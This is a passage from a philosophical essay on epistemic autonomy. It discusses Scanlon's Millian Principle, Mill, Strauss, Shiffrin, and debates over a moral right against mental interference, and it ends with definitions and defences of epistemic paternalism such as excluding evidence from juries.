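The second premise doesn't require citizens to work everything out for themselves. Scanlon's sovereign citizens know that they make mistakes and that they never have all the information they need. Scanlon apparently allows them to consent to protection from false information if they can review the arrangement. His conception of sovereignty therefore resembles Enoch's, which is compatible with deferring to others.

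The third premise is the hardest to defend. Everyone makes decisions without full information, and that alone doesn't stop them from being autonomous. Scanlon also says that autonomy in his sense is compatible with coercion, because a citizen can obey a law she judges to be bad. So it isn't obvious why she couldn't accept a law that hides a few misleading claims from her and remain sovereign in judging everything else.

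The best reply is that a citizen also has to judge the state itself. If officials choose which criticisms she hears, her opinion of them depends on evidence they selected, and so does her opinion of how well they select it. A tax doesn't have this effect, since she can pay it and still read every argument against it. But this reply justifies a much narrower principle than Scanlon's, because someone who lets officials remove false claims about mouthwash loses almost nothing she needs to judge those officials.

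### Why Scanlon changed his mind

Scanlon came to reject the argument partly because of laws against false advertising. These laws exist to stop people from forming false beliefs about products, which is the kind of reason the Millian Principle excludes. Scanlon (2011), in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, says such laws are legitimate, so the principle is too restrictive.

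He also asked why people should bear "unlimited costs" for free expression as long as the costs are of the two excluded kinds. Suppose a false rumour about a household chemical will lead thousands of people to poison themselves. Under the Millian Principle, the state can't count those deaths as a reason to suppress the rumour, because they result from people believing it. In 1972 Scanlon had conceded that even the value of having a just state might be outweighed in some circumstances, but this concession only covers emergencies. The philosopher Susan Brison raised a related objection by asking why autonomy should require non-interference with speech when it doesn't require non-interference elsewhere.

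In a section of *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* headed "A rant: Can we please stop talking about autonomy?", Scanlon (2011) complains that writers use the word for a capacity that free speech improves, for a liberty that others shouldn't interfere with, and for responsibility. He had earlier used it to mean responsibility, reasoning that if audiences are responsible for their own beliefs, nobody can cite those beliefs as a harm that justifies restricting speech. He now calls that "implausibly broad".

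He also thinks he had used a conclusion as a premise. An argument about free speech can start from people's interest in being well placed to make up their minds. Whether the state may restrict speech that would leave them worse placed is a further question. The answer depends on which rules would best protect people's interests, and that depends partly on how governments behave.

In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), Scanlon had already replaced the appeal to autonomy with the interests of three groups. Speakers want to reach other people. Audiences want access to information and opinions. Bystanders benefit from living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture, even if they never speak or listen. On this view the government still can't ban political speech on the grounds that it would mislead people. Citizens have an important interest in making up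 their own minds about politics, and a government with the power to decide what misleads them would threaten that interest. Laws against false advertising don't pose the same threat, because it's usually easier to establish whether an advertisement is true than whether a political or religious doctrine is, and governments are less partisan about competing firms than about competing doctrines.

The interests are social and personal as well as political. Scanlon gives the example of a state that bans the film *Brokeback Mountain* for presenting homosexuality favourably. The ban would be wrong partly because gay rights are a matter for legislation, but also because people have an interest in shaping their society's customs and deciding how to live their private lives. This may be why Scanlon still ranks autonomy theories above theories that base free speech on democracy in his *Comment on Baker's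 autonomy and free speech*.

Scanlon's later view can support rights that individuals hold. He thinks that someone who asserts a moral right claims that certain interests are very important, that protecting them requires limits on what others may do, and that these limits are justified despite their drawbacks. Some rights, such as the right of self-defence, mainly concern private people. So a defender of the viewer could try to show that he has a right against his friend, since his interest in making up his own mind is the same whoever interferes with it. But the case for a strict rule against the friend is much weaker than the case against a censor, who can control what a whole country hears for years, because she controls only one man's evening. It also depends on how often people who interfere in this way get things wrong or go too far.

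### Friends, companies and propaganda

The 1972 argument doesn't apply to friends or companies, because it is about the authority to command. A social media platform that removes posts because they might convince people doesn't claim that its users have a duty to obey it as citizens obey a state, but it can still affect what they hear far more than many governments could.

Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon abandoned a good idea and tries to revive it without the Kantian theory of the state. He argues that making up one's own mind has a special status, which limits how laws, institutional rules and social norms may restrict what people say to each other. A platform's rules against persuasive posts could then face the same objection as a law against them. He would also protect lectures on controversial subjects from protesters who drown out the speaker, because the protesters prevent the audience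 from hearing and considering what the speaker says.

His version still doesn't clearly apply to the dinner invitation in the presenter case, because he uses "interference" mainly to mean coercion or constraint, such as threats, physical obstruction and institutional penalties.

Giving up Scanlon's theory of the state also makes it harder for Godfrey-Smith to explain why autonomy should outweigh other considerations. He admits that one could weigh autonomy against other benefits and harms, but he would rather not do this case by case. He attributes this partly to temperament and partly to distrust of the people who would do the weighing. He makes exceptions for commercial speech and defamation, and accepts special rules for trials and elections. He would reluctantly let governments ban disinformation (deliberate falsehoods) if there were a reliable way to detect insincerity, but he thinks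 this is a bad path in practice. He more firmly opposes coercive measures against honest error, because he sees everyone, including the authorities, as "groping forward".

A government can also steer people's beliefs without restricting anyone's speech, for example by paying a thousand charming presenters to repeat its views. The Millian Principle doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns restrictions on expression. According to a lecture outline from the UCLA School of Law, officials can violate the free-speech clause of the US Constitution's First Amendment through their own speech if they use it to intimidate others. But such intimidation violates free speech because it silences people, which the hired presenters don't do.

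Scanlon considers it clearly objectionable for a government to spread confusion and disinformation, but he doubts that "freedom of speech" is the right name for what this violates. His doubt seems correct. A citizen who hears every critic and is also surrounded by expertly designed propaganda has her freedom of speech, but she could still complain that the government is trying to control what she believes.

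### Mill and the risk of being wrong

Mill gave a different argument for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that a government suppresses may be true, or contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear anyone defend it will come to hold the true opinion as a "dead dogma", without understanding the reasons for it or letting it affect how they live. Mill accused censors of assuming their own infallibility. He objected to their deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not to their feeling certain.

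An essay on The Victorian Web separates two arguments for free discussion. One is that it helps people reach true beliefs. The other is that people need it to have rational grounds for the beliefs they already hold, because they are fallible and can't reasonably be confident in an opinion that nobody is free to challenge. For example, a patient's trust in a vaccine is more reasonable if critics were free to publish evidence against it, even if they never found any.

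The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Mill as claiming only that open discussion works better than letting an arbiter suppress whatever the arbiter thinks is false, so he doesn't need to assume that truth always wins. He also accepts that discussion needs time. In his example, a newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

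The argument from truth is a good argument for a general policy against censorship, since governments that suppress opinions are often wrong about them. It is less useful to the viewer because it depends on what suppression usually does to people's beliefs. If suppression reliably improved beliefs on some subject, the argument would not count against it there. Even when free discussion does help, the benefit may go to somebody else. Mill thought the clash of opinions did most good to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", and the viewer, enthralled by a deep voice, is neither calm nor disinterested. The public debate also loses nothing if he misses one programme. Mill called the individual sovereign over his own mind, but he gave his argument for free speech separately from his general principle of liberty. A defender of the viewer would do better to start from that sovereignty than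 from the benefits of debate.

### Strauss on censorship and lying

Scanlon's 1972 principle also protects liars for the same reason it protects honest persuaders. In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, the legal scholar David Strauss (1991) defends a principle that distinguishes the two. His persuasion principle forbids the government to suppress speech on the ground that it is likely to persuade people to do something the government considers harmful. This resembles the second half of the Millian Principle, but Strauss takes persuasion to involve some appeal to reason.

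He argues that suppressing persuasive speech is wrong for some of the same reasons that manipulative lies are wrong. Someone who lies to a woman to get her to invest in his company gives her false premises so that her own reasoning will serve his purposes. A censor keeps premises from her so that she won't reach a conclusion he dislikes. The liar and the censor both interfere with her control over her own reasoning.

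Strauss's persuasion principle doesn't protect lies in advertising, because a lie doesn't persuade in his sense. *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) argues more generally that autonomy theories tend to support government restrictions on deception, at least when the restrictions are meant to protect the autonomy of the people deceived. Autonomy, which made laws against false advertising look illegitimate in Scanlon's theory, can therefore help to justify them in Strauss's. The justification is weaker when a law also covers sincere mistakes, because a company that believes its useless tonic works is not trying to manipulate anyone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that a Millian case for tolerating false statements may not extend to lies.

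Strauss's reasoning also supports a claim against private people. If a lie is wrong because it takes over part of someone's reasoning, that person has a complaint against the liar whether or not the liar works for the government. But the persuasion principle applies only to the government, and Strauss admits that it therefore has a "libertarian bias" and gives too little weight to comparable wrongs by private parties. He also allows severe enough consequences to override the principle. He thinks the appeal to autonomy can help determine how severe they must be, without an open-ended weighing of harms and benefits.

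The friend in the presenter case doesn't lie, but she acts because the presenter would convince the viewer, and Strauss says governments may not act on that kind of reason. She could reply that a deep voice isn't an argument, so she is protecting the viewer's reasoning from something that bypasses it. That is fair as far as the voice goes, but she can't block the voice without also blocking what the presenter had to say, which the viewer then never gets to consider. If her reply were enough, a censor could use it to justify silencing any charming speaker.

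### Shiffrin's thinkers

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2011) argues that freedom of speech is justified by people's needs as thinkers, because it protects the free development and operation of the mind. People need to express their thoughts in order to examine them and decide which ones they really endorse, and they can know other people only if those people express their thoughts too. Her account can explain why even a diary, which has no audience, deserves protection.

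Scanlon quotes her list of the interests that people have as thinkers. In short, a thinker has interests in:

- developing the ability to respond to reasons and facts
- believing and understanding true things about herself and her surroundings
- using her imagination, including to explore impossible worlds
- becoming an individual with a perspective of her own
- acquiring the knowledge and character that she needs to act morally
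- pursuing all of these through free and authentic processes
- living among other people who can develop in the same way
- being recognised for the person she is and treated morally well

This list can explain why the presenter case is difficult. The friend serves the viewer's interest in believing true things, but she arguably sets back his interest in reaching them through free and authentic processes. If only true belief mattered, her visit would simply benefit him.

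Shiffrin gives three ways in which a law or government activity can fail to respect these interests. It can ban the free operation of people's minds or something necessary for it. Its effects can objectionably interfere with people's minds. Or its rationale can be inconsistent with valuing the protection of their minds. The third test resembles Scanlon's attempt to exclude certain justifications. Government disinformation could fail the second test even if it leaves everyone free to speak.

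The limits of such a theory are hard to identify. Scanlon asks whether a government violates freedom of speech by failing to fund decent schools, and whether it matters if its reason is that uneducated people are easier to rule or that voters like low taxes. He thinks either reason would show that the government doesn't properly value citizens' minds, but he isn't sure that acting on either would violate freedom of speech. A defender of epistemic autonomy can avoid part of this problem by objecting to interference with people's inquiry without also claiming that others must pay for their education.

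Scanlon also finds Shiffrin's emphasis on self-development "unhelpfully monistic and high-minded", since people often want true beliefs for ordinary reasons, such as catching a train. The value of expressing one's mind doesn't help much in deciding which speech to protect, because it applies even to a man who insults his neighbours or gives orders to his criminal accomplices. But he thinks this generality is an advantage when the subject is thought, because people have a strong objection to government interference with the working of their minds, whatever they are thinking about. He concludes that Shiffrin's argument really rests on freedom of thought, which human rights law protects separately from freedom of expression.

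Other readers see promise in that foundation. In *Seana Shiffrin's thinker-based freedom of speech*, Vincent Blasi describes himself as an instinctive consequentialist, inclined to judge free-speech rules by their results, but says no non-consequentialist account has ever tempted him so much. He observes that Milton and Mill, like Shiffrin, started from the importance of freedom of thought. In *Seana Shiffrin's thinker-based theory of free speech*, James Weinstein says the interests Shiffrin lists are relatively uncontroversial, though he questions whether the theory would work in practice.

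Shiffrin's argument comes closest to giving individuals a claim over their own beliefs. The interests she lists belong to each thinker, so a citizen could object to a law that disregards her interests even if it made everybody else better informed. But Shiffrin's three tests apply to laws and governments, and the viewer's complaint is against a friend. To extend the claim to friends, a defender would have to show that interfering with someone's mind is wrong because of what it does to that person, and not only because governments are powerful and often abuse their power. The defender could start from the last interest on Shiffrin's list, which concerns how other people treat a thinker, since a friend can treat him badly too.

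## A moral right over one's own mind

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking him wrongs him, even if the operation does him good. This is true whether or not she works for the government and whether or not he looks after his body well. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) note that an English judge, Baroness Hale, called the right to bodily integrity "the most important of civil rights". A similar right over the mind would bind friends as well as officials, something Shiffrin's account of thinkers' interests doesn't establish.

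### Thoughts as a person's own business

A man who has quit smoking thinks about cigarettes whenever he smells smoke. He wants to be rid of these thoughts, and a therapy or a brain device might help. In *Thinking What We Want*, Emma Dore-Horgan and Thomas Douglas (2026) argue that he has a moral right not to be stopped from using either one.

Dore-Horgan and Douglas argue that people have a right to acquire control over anything that is personal to them and that they have a powerful interest in controlling. The standard example is the body. People may use contraception, have a vasectomy or try hypnotherapy for their digestion, partly because these things matter a great deal to them and partly because their bodies are personal to them. Thoughts seem to meet both conditions too. How well someone's life goes depends heavily on what happens in their mind, and thoughts are, in a phrase they take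 from George Sher, "totally and entirely ours". They think the right covers more than improving one's health. If the smoker's thoughts caused him no distress and he merely preferred to have fewer of them, it would still seem wrong to stop him from reducing them.

The strength of a person's interest in mental control depends on what makes a life go well, so Dore-Horgan and Douglas consider three kinds of theory:

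- Objective-list theories say that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Many of the lists include control over one's life, or something close to it such as autonomy, and often treat it as good in itself.
- Mental-state theories say that wellbeing consists in having the right mental states, such as pleasure. On these theories control isn't good in itself, but people who have it tend to use it to produce the states that are.
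- Desire theories say that people do well when they get what they want. Control helps them get the thoughts they want, and it is also good in itself for anyone who wants to have it.

All three theories support the smoker, but they differ on cases where someone else would manage a person's mind better than he would. Suppose a kind neuroscientist could give a man happier thoughts than he would ever produce himself. If only pleasure matters, it's in his interest for her to take control. He has an interest in keeping control only if it is good in itself or he wants it. The friend in the presenter case also manages the viewer's beliefs better than the viewer does, so mental-state theories offer little support for the viewer's claim to control them.

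The second condition is less straightforward than it looks, because Sher's phrase specifies whose thoughts they are, but other people can still have a stake in them. A man's political beliefs can affect his neighbours through his vote, just as an infection entirely within his own body can spread to them. People keep strong rights over their bodies even though infections spread, so this doesn't defeat the analogy, but the personal nature of thoughts can't settle every case.

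Dore-Horgan and Douglas defend only a right not to be thwarted in acquiring mental control. This right doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the smoker's therapy or allow him to steal a device. But the same two conditions seem to support a right against people who would take mental control away, because doing so sets back the same interest in the same personal matter.

### Lucien's mood

Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, defends that further right without relying on any theory of wellbeing. He uses "right" to mean only a pro tanto claim against being treated in a certain way.

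Douglas's main example is Lucien, who has been feeling gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. One night, while Lucien sleeps, his housemate attaches electrodes to Lucien's head and passes a small current through the mood centres of his brain. Lucien's mood improves for a week, with no other effects. Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien, and he looks for the right that explains why.

Lack of consent doesn't by itself explain why she wronged Lucien. A stranger who compliments his clothes or tells him off for dropping litter also changes his state of mind without asking, but doesn't wrong him. Lack of consent matters only if he already has some other right that his consent would waive.

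The housemate seems to wrong Lucien even if she doesn't reduce his control over his mood. Douglas imagines that a brain tumour holds Lucien's gloom at a level he can't change, so she has no control to take away. She also seems to wrong him if a barista has been secretly drugging his coffee and causing all of his gloom. In that case his mood was already someone else's doing, so the problem isn't that she made it so.

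A change of mood can also affect what Lucien wants and plans, so the wrong might lie in interfering with his thinking. To rule this out, Douglas changes the example so that Lucien is gloomy only in dreams he never remembers. The barista's drug now makes him dream that he is lying on his back, watching clouds and feeling a bit gloomy. The current makes these dreams slightly more pleasant and has no effect on his waking life. Douglas thinks the housemate still wrongs Lucien, "at least mildly".

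She does interfere with his body by putting electrodes on his scalp. But suppose the current changed his brain just as much without changing any of his mental states. That seems less intrusive to Douglas, so he concludes that people have a right against mental interference as well as a right against bodily interference. The two rights can differ even if the mind depends entirely on the brain, because a tiny change to a brain might make a large change to a mind. Similarly, someone who owns a copy of a book can object if you burn it, while the copyright holder can object if you plagiarise it.

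Not everyone will share Douglas's reaction to a dream that nobody remembers. A simpler pair of cases from Douglas and Forsberg, which William Ratoff (2024) discusses in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, is more convincing. In one case, a barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a sad customer's coffee, and in the other, she secretly puts a mild asthma drug in a wheezy customer's coffee. Giving the antidepressant seems worse, although she interferes with both customers' bodies to a similar degree.

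If Douglas is correct, slipping someone a drug that plants a belief would infringe this right. But the right also protects moods and dreams that Lucien never controlled, and Douglas doubts that it can be derived from autonomy. He admits that his argument from cases doesn't show what the right is based on.

In his 2026 book *Protecting Minds*, Douglas adds the argument that people own themselves and therefore their minds, which gives them a right against interference with their minds. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel had similarly argued that anyone who accepts self-ownership of bodies has a compelling reason to accept it for minds. But Ligthart (2025) observes in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* that even if self-ownership justifies such a right, we can't infer much from it about what would infringe that right.

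### Every conversation changes a mind

It's hard to say what would infringe a right over the mind, because a person can go all day without anyone touching him but can't have a conversation without someone affecting what he thinks. A right against all mental influence would rule out teaching, gossip and warnings about fires. Asking people's permission first wouldn't solve this, because the question itself would affect what they think.

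A right over one's body faces a milder version of this problem. Someone who turns on a light sends photons into other people's eyes, and Douglas says such interferences are too trivial to infringe anyone's rights. Many mental influences are trivial too, but a single conversation can change the course of someone's life, and when it does, usually nobody has done anything wrong.

Ligthart suggests that people implicitly consent to much of this influence, for example by reading the news or going to a crowded pub. But in Ratoff's example, a speaker on a soapbox suddenly and loudly gives a compelling argument on a busy street, and a passer-by who can't help hearing it changes his mind about something important. The passer-by didn't consent, yet the speaker has done nothing wrong, so consent can't be the only thing that makes influence permissible. Implied consent can also excuse too much. Ratoff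 suggests that people who buy *Vogue* may waive their right against the influence of its advertisements. By that reasoning, anyone who knows that websites manipulate their visitors would have little ground for complaint after visiting one.

The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno propose that an act threatens mental integrity only if it directly manipulates the brain's signals, lacks informed consent, and causes harm. Ligthart objects that these conditions would exclude secretly running a current through someone's brain to make them happier. Harm also isn't enough to make an influence wrongful, since a loved one who sincerely tells you that you are a disappointment can devastate you without violating your rights.

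Ligthart prefers a right against *significant* interference, and leaves courts to decide what counts as significant. Douglas also thinks the size of an interference matters, and in a June 2026 post for the Page 99 Test blog he suggests that it may depend on how important the altered mental state is. Someone's belief that the scientific method is reliable is important because so many of their other beliefs depend on it. An attachment to a friend who died long ago can be important just because the person considers it important. Differences in importance help explain why some interferences are worse than others, but they don't distinguish the soapbox speaker from the barista, because the speaker may well have changed something more important.

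The speaker and the barista may differ in how they produce the change. Bublitz and Merkel distinguish direct interventions, which reach the brain by some route other than the senses, from indirect ones, which people perceive and process psychologically. They propose that indirect interventions are permissible at first sight and direct ones aren't. This gives the right result in both cases, but Ratoff points to indirect influences that are clearly wrong. One is Bublitz and Merkel's own example of an online shop that flashes a brand at its customers too briefly for them to notice, to make them like it more. Another is the Chinese state forcing Uighurs in camps to sing repeatedly about their love for the Communist Party.

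Ratoff therefore defines the right as a right to form one's attitudes, which include beliefs, desires and intentions, in light of reasons. On his account, you may change someone's mind only by giving them a reason for the change, such as evidence that a claim is true, unless they have consented to another method. The soapbox speaker offers people reasons, but the barista doesn't. The camp guards don't either, because being forced to sing about a party is no reason to admire it.

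The subliminal advertisement is harder to exclude because familiarity may be a reason to prefer a brand. Familiar brands are more likely to be widely used, and widely used products are more likely to be satisfactory. Ratoff therefore requires the reasons to be overt, meaning that they influence the person without bypassing their awareness.

In its final form, Ratoff's right protects people against secret brain stimulation, mind-altering drugs, hypnosis without consent, subliminal messages and brainwashing. It also makes some nudges and a lot of advertising wrong unless something justifies or excuses them. He discusses a 1978 television commercial for Tab, a diet cola, which told viewers that the drink had one calorie and showed beautiful people drinking it. The calorie count is a reason to buy Tab, but the fact that beautiful people drink it in the commercial probably isn't.

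The Uehiro Oxford Institute gives a similar summary of the view in Douglas's book, saying that the right protects people against actions that significantly change their mental states through processes that do not respond to the reasons for or against the change. Besides subliminal images, Douglas includes loot boxes (randomised rewards in computer games) because they can work by conditioning players.

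It isn't clear how such accounts should treat ordinary influences that don't seem to involve reasoning. Douglas's earlier article gives the example of someone who makes her date feel attracted to her by wearing perfume. Ratoff's broad conception of reasons may cover this, since he says the smell of fresh bread is a reason to feel hungry and sad music is a reason for certain feelings. But if almost anything that usually causes a feeling counts as a reason for it, his test excludes very little.

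The test works better for beliefs. A reason to believe something has to bear on whether it is true, so a presenter's deep voice is no reason to believe that the Israeli government's plan for the courts is democratic. But the test doesn't rule out some serious wrongs, including lying. Ratoff says that if I tell you over the phone that I have dyed my hair black, I don't violate your right to mental autonomy, "irrespective of whether I am actually telling the truth". He would need another right to explain what is wrong with lying. He would also have to reject the view, held by defenders of a right to "revelatory autonomy", that giving good reasons can itself be an intrusion.

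The friend in the presenter case doesn't seem to violate Ratoff's right either. To do so, she would have to cause the viewer to form or revise an attitude without giving him an overt reason for it. Her invitation to dinner only prevents him from forming one, and his other beliefs about the courts still rest on whatever reasons he had. To violate Douglas's right, she would also have to alter the viewer's mental states. If anyone infringes these rights, it may be the presenter, assuming he deliberately uses his voice to win people over, although the viewer might have waived his right by choosing to watch.

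The rights that Ratoff and Douglas defend protect people from certain ways of interfering with their minds, but the viewer needs his access to evidence protected. Dore-Horgan and Douglas's right comes closer, because it protects steps people take in the outside world to control their thoughts. However, they exclude from it some people who use that control badly.

### Jon and the right to believe badly

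Dore-Horgan and Douglas imagine a man called Jon who wants to go on believing that global warming is a myth. He wants to use neurofeedback, which shows people their own brain activity as it happens, because it could help him train his brain to resist evidence and arguments. Like the smoker, he is trying to gain control over his own thoughts, so he seems to have the same right to be left alone.

Dore-Horgan and Douglas argue that people have moral duties about how they form their beliefs, because everyone depends on others for information and for help in noticing mistakes. A community can make sense of the world only if its members use methods likely to lead to the truth. Jon wants to train his brain so that he can neglect the duty to use such methods. Dore-Horgan and Douglas conclude that others don't have to let him, at least if they have overwhelming evidence of what he plans to do. They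 say the same about Iris, who wants a pill that will strengthen her contempt for Black people, and Henry, who wants a device that will keep him from remembering that he assaulted someone.

This conclusion could mean either that the right has an inherent limit and never covered Jon's plan, or that it covers his plan but other considerations outweigh it. Suppose his sister hides the neurofeedback equipment. If the right has an inherent limit, she hasn't infringed it, so it doesn't require her to justify hiding the equipment. If the right is outweighed, she needs a good enough reason, and she shouldn't hide the equipment if talking to him would work just as well.

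Dore-Horgan and Douglas favour an inherent limit on the right, though they are open to the other view. They compare it with other rights: freedom of expression doesn't cover hate speech, and a right to privacy doesn't obviously entitle people to be violent at home. They also think that someone who infringes a right, even justifiably, typically owes its holder an apology or compensation, but it doesn't seem to them that anyone would owe Jon either.

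That seems less clear if Jon uses a more ordinary method. Suppose he keeps up his belief by reading a magazine for climate sceptics, and his sister secretly cancels his subscription. Many people would think she owes him an apology, although the magazine serves the same purpose as the neurofeedback. Dore-Horgan and Douglas seem committed to disagreeing, since they reject a moral right to seek the means of maintaining false beliefs in a footnote about reading and listening. They allow that there may be other grounds for legally protecting access to false speech, such as the value of open discussion.

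This would make the right much less useful to the viewer. He also relies on a source that is unlikely to lead him to the truth, so his friend could claim that he has lost the right's protection. Dore-Horgan and Douglas might reply that he doesn't know the presenter is unreliable, whereas Jon deliberately makes himself unresponsive to evidence. They also leave open whether the right covers some breaches of duty. But unless it covers many of them, people will have a right to control their own thoughts mainly when they use it well, and the person who wants to interfere will often be the one judging whether they do.

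Their explanation of Jon's duty also fits better with the view that his right is outweighed than with the view that it has an inherent limit. He has the duty because he belongs to a community whose members depend on each other. If he lived alone on an island and never spoke to anyone, he would presumably have no such duty, and his right would protect his training. So the objection to his plan is mainly that it harms other people, and harm to others can outweigh a right. That harm could be large if Jon advises a government and tiny if he keeps his opinions to himself. An inherent limit would apply equally in both cases, as long as he breaches the duty.

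On either view, Jon still has some protection against others changing his false belief. Dore-Horgan and Douglas distinguish between stopping a person from acquiring or sustaining bad thoughts and interfering with the thoughts he already has. They think others plausibly have a duty to tolerate someone's racist thoughts if he keeps them to himself. He may not have had a fair chance to avoid having them, whereas someone who wants a pill to strengthen them can choose not to seek it. Changing his thoughts by stimulating his brain would also be more intrusive than keeping the pill from him. By the same reasoning, Jon's sister might be allowed to hide his equipment, but she would need a much stronger justification to use it to make him believe in global warming.

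### Freedom of thought in law

Human rights law usually treats freedom of thought as an absolute right, meaning no public benefit can justify infringing it. People can then think whatever they like, however badly they reason, though the law may still limit what they say or do. Simon McCarthy-Jones, who has written a book on free thought, told The Freethinker he came to worry that such a right could "steamroll over any other concern".

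Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, examined the right to freedom of thought in a 2021 report. According to *Enslaving Minds*, a 2025 article, he suggested that the right would usually forbid changing people's thoughts through coercion or directly through brain chemistry. Ligthart adds that Shaheed noted growing scholarly support for also forbidding manipulation, which works through psychological processes instead of bypassing them. Dore-Horgan and Douglas cite the report in connection with a broader reading, on which freedom of thought requires access to information and a variety of viewpoints. On that reading, the right would come much closer to covering the viewer's complaint.

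But an absolute right is harder to defend the more influences it covers. As *Enslaving Minds* points out, philosophers generally regard manipulation as a pro tanto wrong that can sometimes be justified, and it makes no sense to give people absolute protection against justifiable wrongs.

Bublitz and Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). This right would entitle people to control their own states of mind and forbid others to interfere severely by undermining that control or exploiting existing mental weaknesses. In one of their cases, a restaurant secretly adds a small dose of the hormone ghrelin to its customers' drinks so that they feel hungrier and order more food. The customers suffer no other noticeable effects, but the restaurant has still tampered with their minds.

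Ligthart thinks existing law already contains much of what such a right would need. The European Convention on Human Rights protects mental integrity as part of the right to respect for private life, and courts have applied this protection to defamation and threats as well as physical interventions. The right is qualified, so governments may infringe it if they have a legal basis and doing so is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Ligthart is therefore comfortable with giving it a broad scope. German constitutional law, for example, recognises a right to feed pigeons in the park, but the state can still restrict it.

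Ligthart's approach requires stronger reasons for more severe interferences, including those that leave a person less control over their own mind or cause them distress. If a government banned Jon from using neurofeedback and a court found the interference significant, the government would have to explain what the ban achieved and why a milder measure wouldn't do. Jon's sister usually wouldn't have to explain herself this way, because human rights mostly govern relations between states and citizens.

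## Epistemic paternalism and the case for it

The friend who keeps the viewer away from his programme resembles a judge who keeps a defendant's criminal record from a jury. Both practise epistemic paternalism: they control what others learn to help them reach a better answer. Most philosophers who have written about the practice think it is sometimes justified. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, notes that hardly anyone has argued that it is always or nearly always wrong. She adds that this lack of opposition may not mean much, because philosophers like to defend controversial theses.

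### Four definitions

Jackson starts from a definition of epistemic paternalism that she finds in the work of Alvin Goldman, who first defended the practice philosophically in 1991. On this definition, it means withholding evidence from someone, without their consent, to make them more likely to believe truths or avoid errors. This assumes veritism, the view that true belief and the avoidance of error are the only ultimate epistemic goods. But a teacher might hide the answer key from a pupil who has guessed the right answer, so that the pupil will work out why it is right. The pupil already believes the right answer, but the teacher wants her to know it. Jackson sees no reason to exclude such motives by definition, so her second version says only that the interference is for the person's own epistemic good.

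This definition still covers only withholding information, and people can manage someone's inquiry in other ways. They can reveal the ending of a film to someone who asked not to hear it, or tell a patient a diagnosis she would rather not know. A teacher can present two theories, dwell on the simplicity of one and never mention that the other explains more. Order matters too, since patients may choose differently depending on which facts about their treatment options come first. Jackson cites researchers who argue that patients decide better when the most important facts come first. She therefore gives a third definition, on which epistemic paternalism is interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good.

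Other philosophers require that the interference happen "without consulting them" rather than "without their consent". Jackson objects that if I ask whether I may interfere, you refuse and I do it anyway, I have consulted you but am still being paternalistic. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, interprets the consultation condition so that someone who knows what you want and disregards it also fails to consult you. The two conditions then mostly cover the same cases.

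The third definition is also too broad. Suppose you write a book on the philosophy of mind, a professor assigns it, and her students' views improve. None of them consented to your writing it, but you haven't treated them paternalistically. Jackson first adds that the interference must be intentional. Otherwise people would constantly be paternalistic, because there is always evidence they could have shared but didn't.

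That doesn't fully deal with the book case, since you probably did hope to improve somebody's beliefs. Having no particular reader in mind doesn't help either, because a government that walls off a dangerous part of a mountain path is paternalistic towards hikers it knows nothing about. Jackson suggests that consent to reading the book matters, which a student gives by taking it off the library shelf. The presenter case also raises the issue of consent, because the viewer agrees to have dinner but not to be kept from the programme.

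Finally, a talkative neighbour may deliberately tell you more about his job than you wanted to know, but this seems too slight to count as epistemic paternalism. Jackson's fourth definition is *intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good*. She thinks something close to this is right, though she admits that "significantly" and "consent" need more explanation.

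### Mixed motives

People rarely interfere with an inquiry purely for the inquirer's epistemic good. A judge who controls what the jury hears wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. Jackson suspects that the judge would care much less about correcting the jurors' false beliefs if those beliefs would lead them to the right verdict. Parents and teachers care what children believe about drugs because they don't want children to take drugs. Jackson's more plausible examples of a purely epistemic motive come from abstract subjects. For example, a philosophy teacher might steer her students through the debate over whether properties such as redness exist in addition to red things, just so that the students understand it.

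This makes epistemic paternalism hard to define. If it requires a purely epistemic motive, it hardly ever happens, and most of the examples in the literature don't qualify. If mixed motives are allowed, it's less clear why it needs a different justification from a seat-belt law.

The dilemma matters less to the viewer. He can object to his friend managing what he hears whether she wants him to be right about the courts or to vote sensibly. Her motive matters more to her defence. If she is also protecting the courts, she can appeal to everyone who depends on them, but she can no longer say she did it just for him.

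### Goldman and the jury

Goldman argues against a principle that sounds hard to deny. Suppose one person is trying to settle a question and another controls some of the evidence. According to the principle, the second person should, from a purely epistemic point of view, give the first all the relevant evidence she can provide at negligible cost (quoted in full in Joshi 2025, *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*). If people ought to base their beliefs on all the available evidence, it seems to follow that others should make evidence available to them.

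Courts routinely violate this principle. Suppose a man with two burglary convictions is on trial for burglary again. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (reproduced in an older wording in Open Casebook's *Relevance*) lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfairly prejudicing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Rule 404 restricts using someone's character to show how he acted on a particular occasion. So the jurors may never hear about the convictions, though most would want to.

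Withholding relevant evidence can make people more accurate if they would give it too much weight. Suppose the other evidence in a trial makes it 50 per cent likely that the defendant is guilty, and a careful reasoner who learned about his previous convictions would raise this to 60 per cent. Jurors who would jump to 90 per cent will be closer to the right figure if they never find out about the convictions.

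*Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes Goldman as saying that such rules protect jurors "from their own 'folly'", as parents might keep dangerous toys away from children. Goldman thinks we should ask when such protection leads to true beliefs. He finds similar practices outside the courts. Health classes don't give drug dealers equal time to argue that their products are safe, and regulators keep false claims out of advertisements because buyers can't easily check them.

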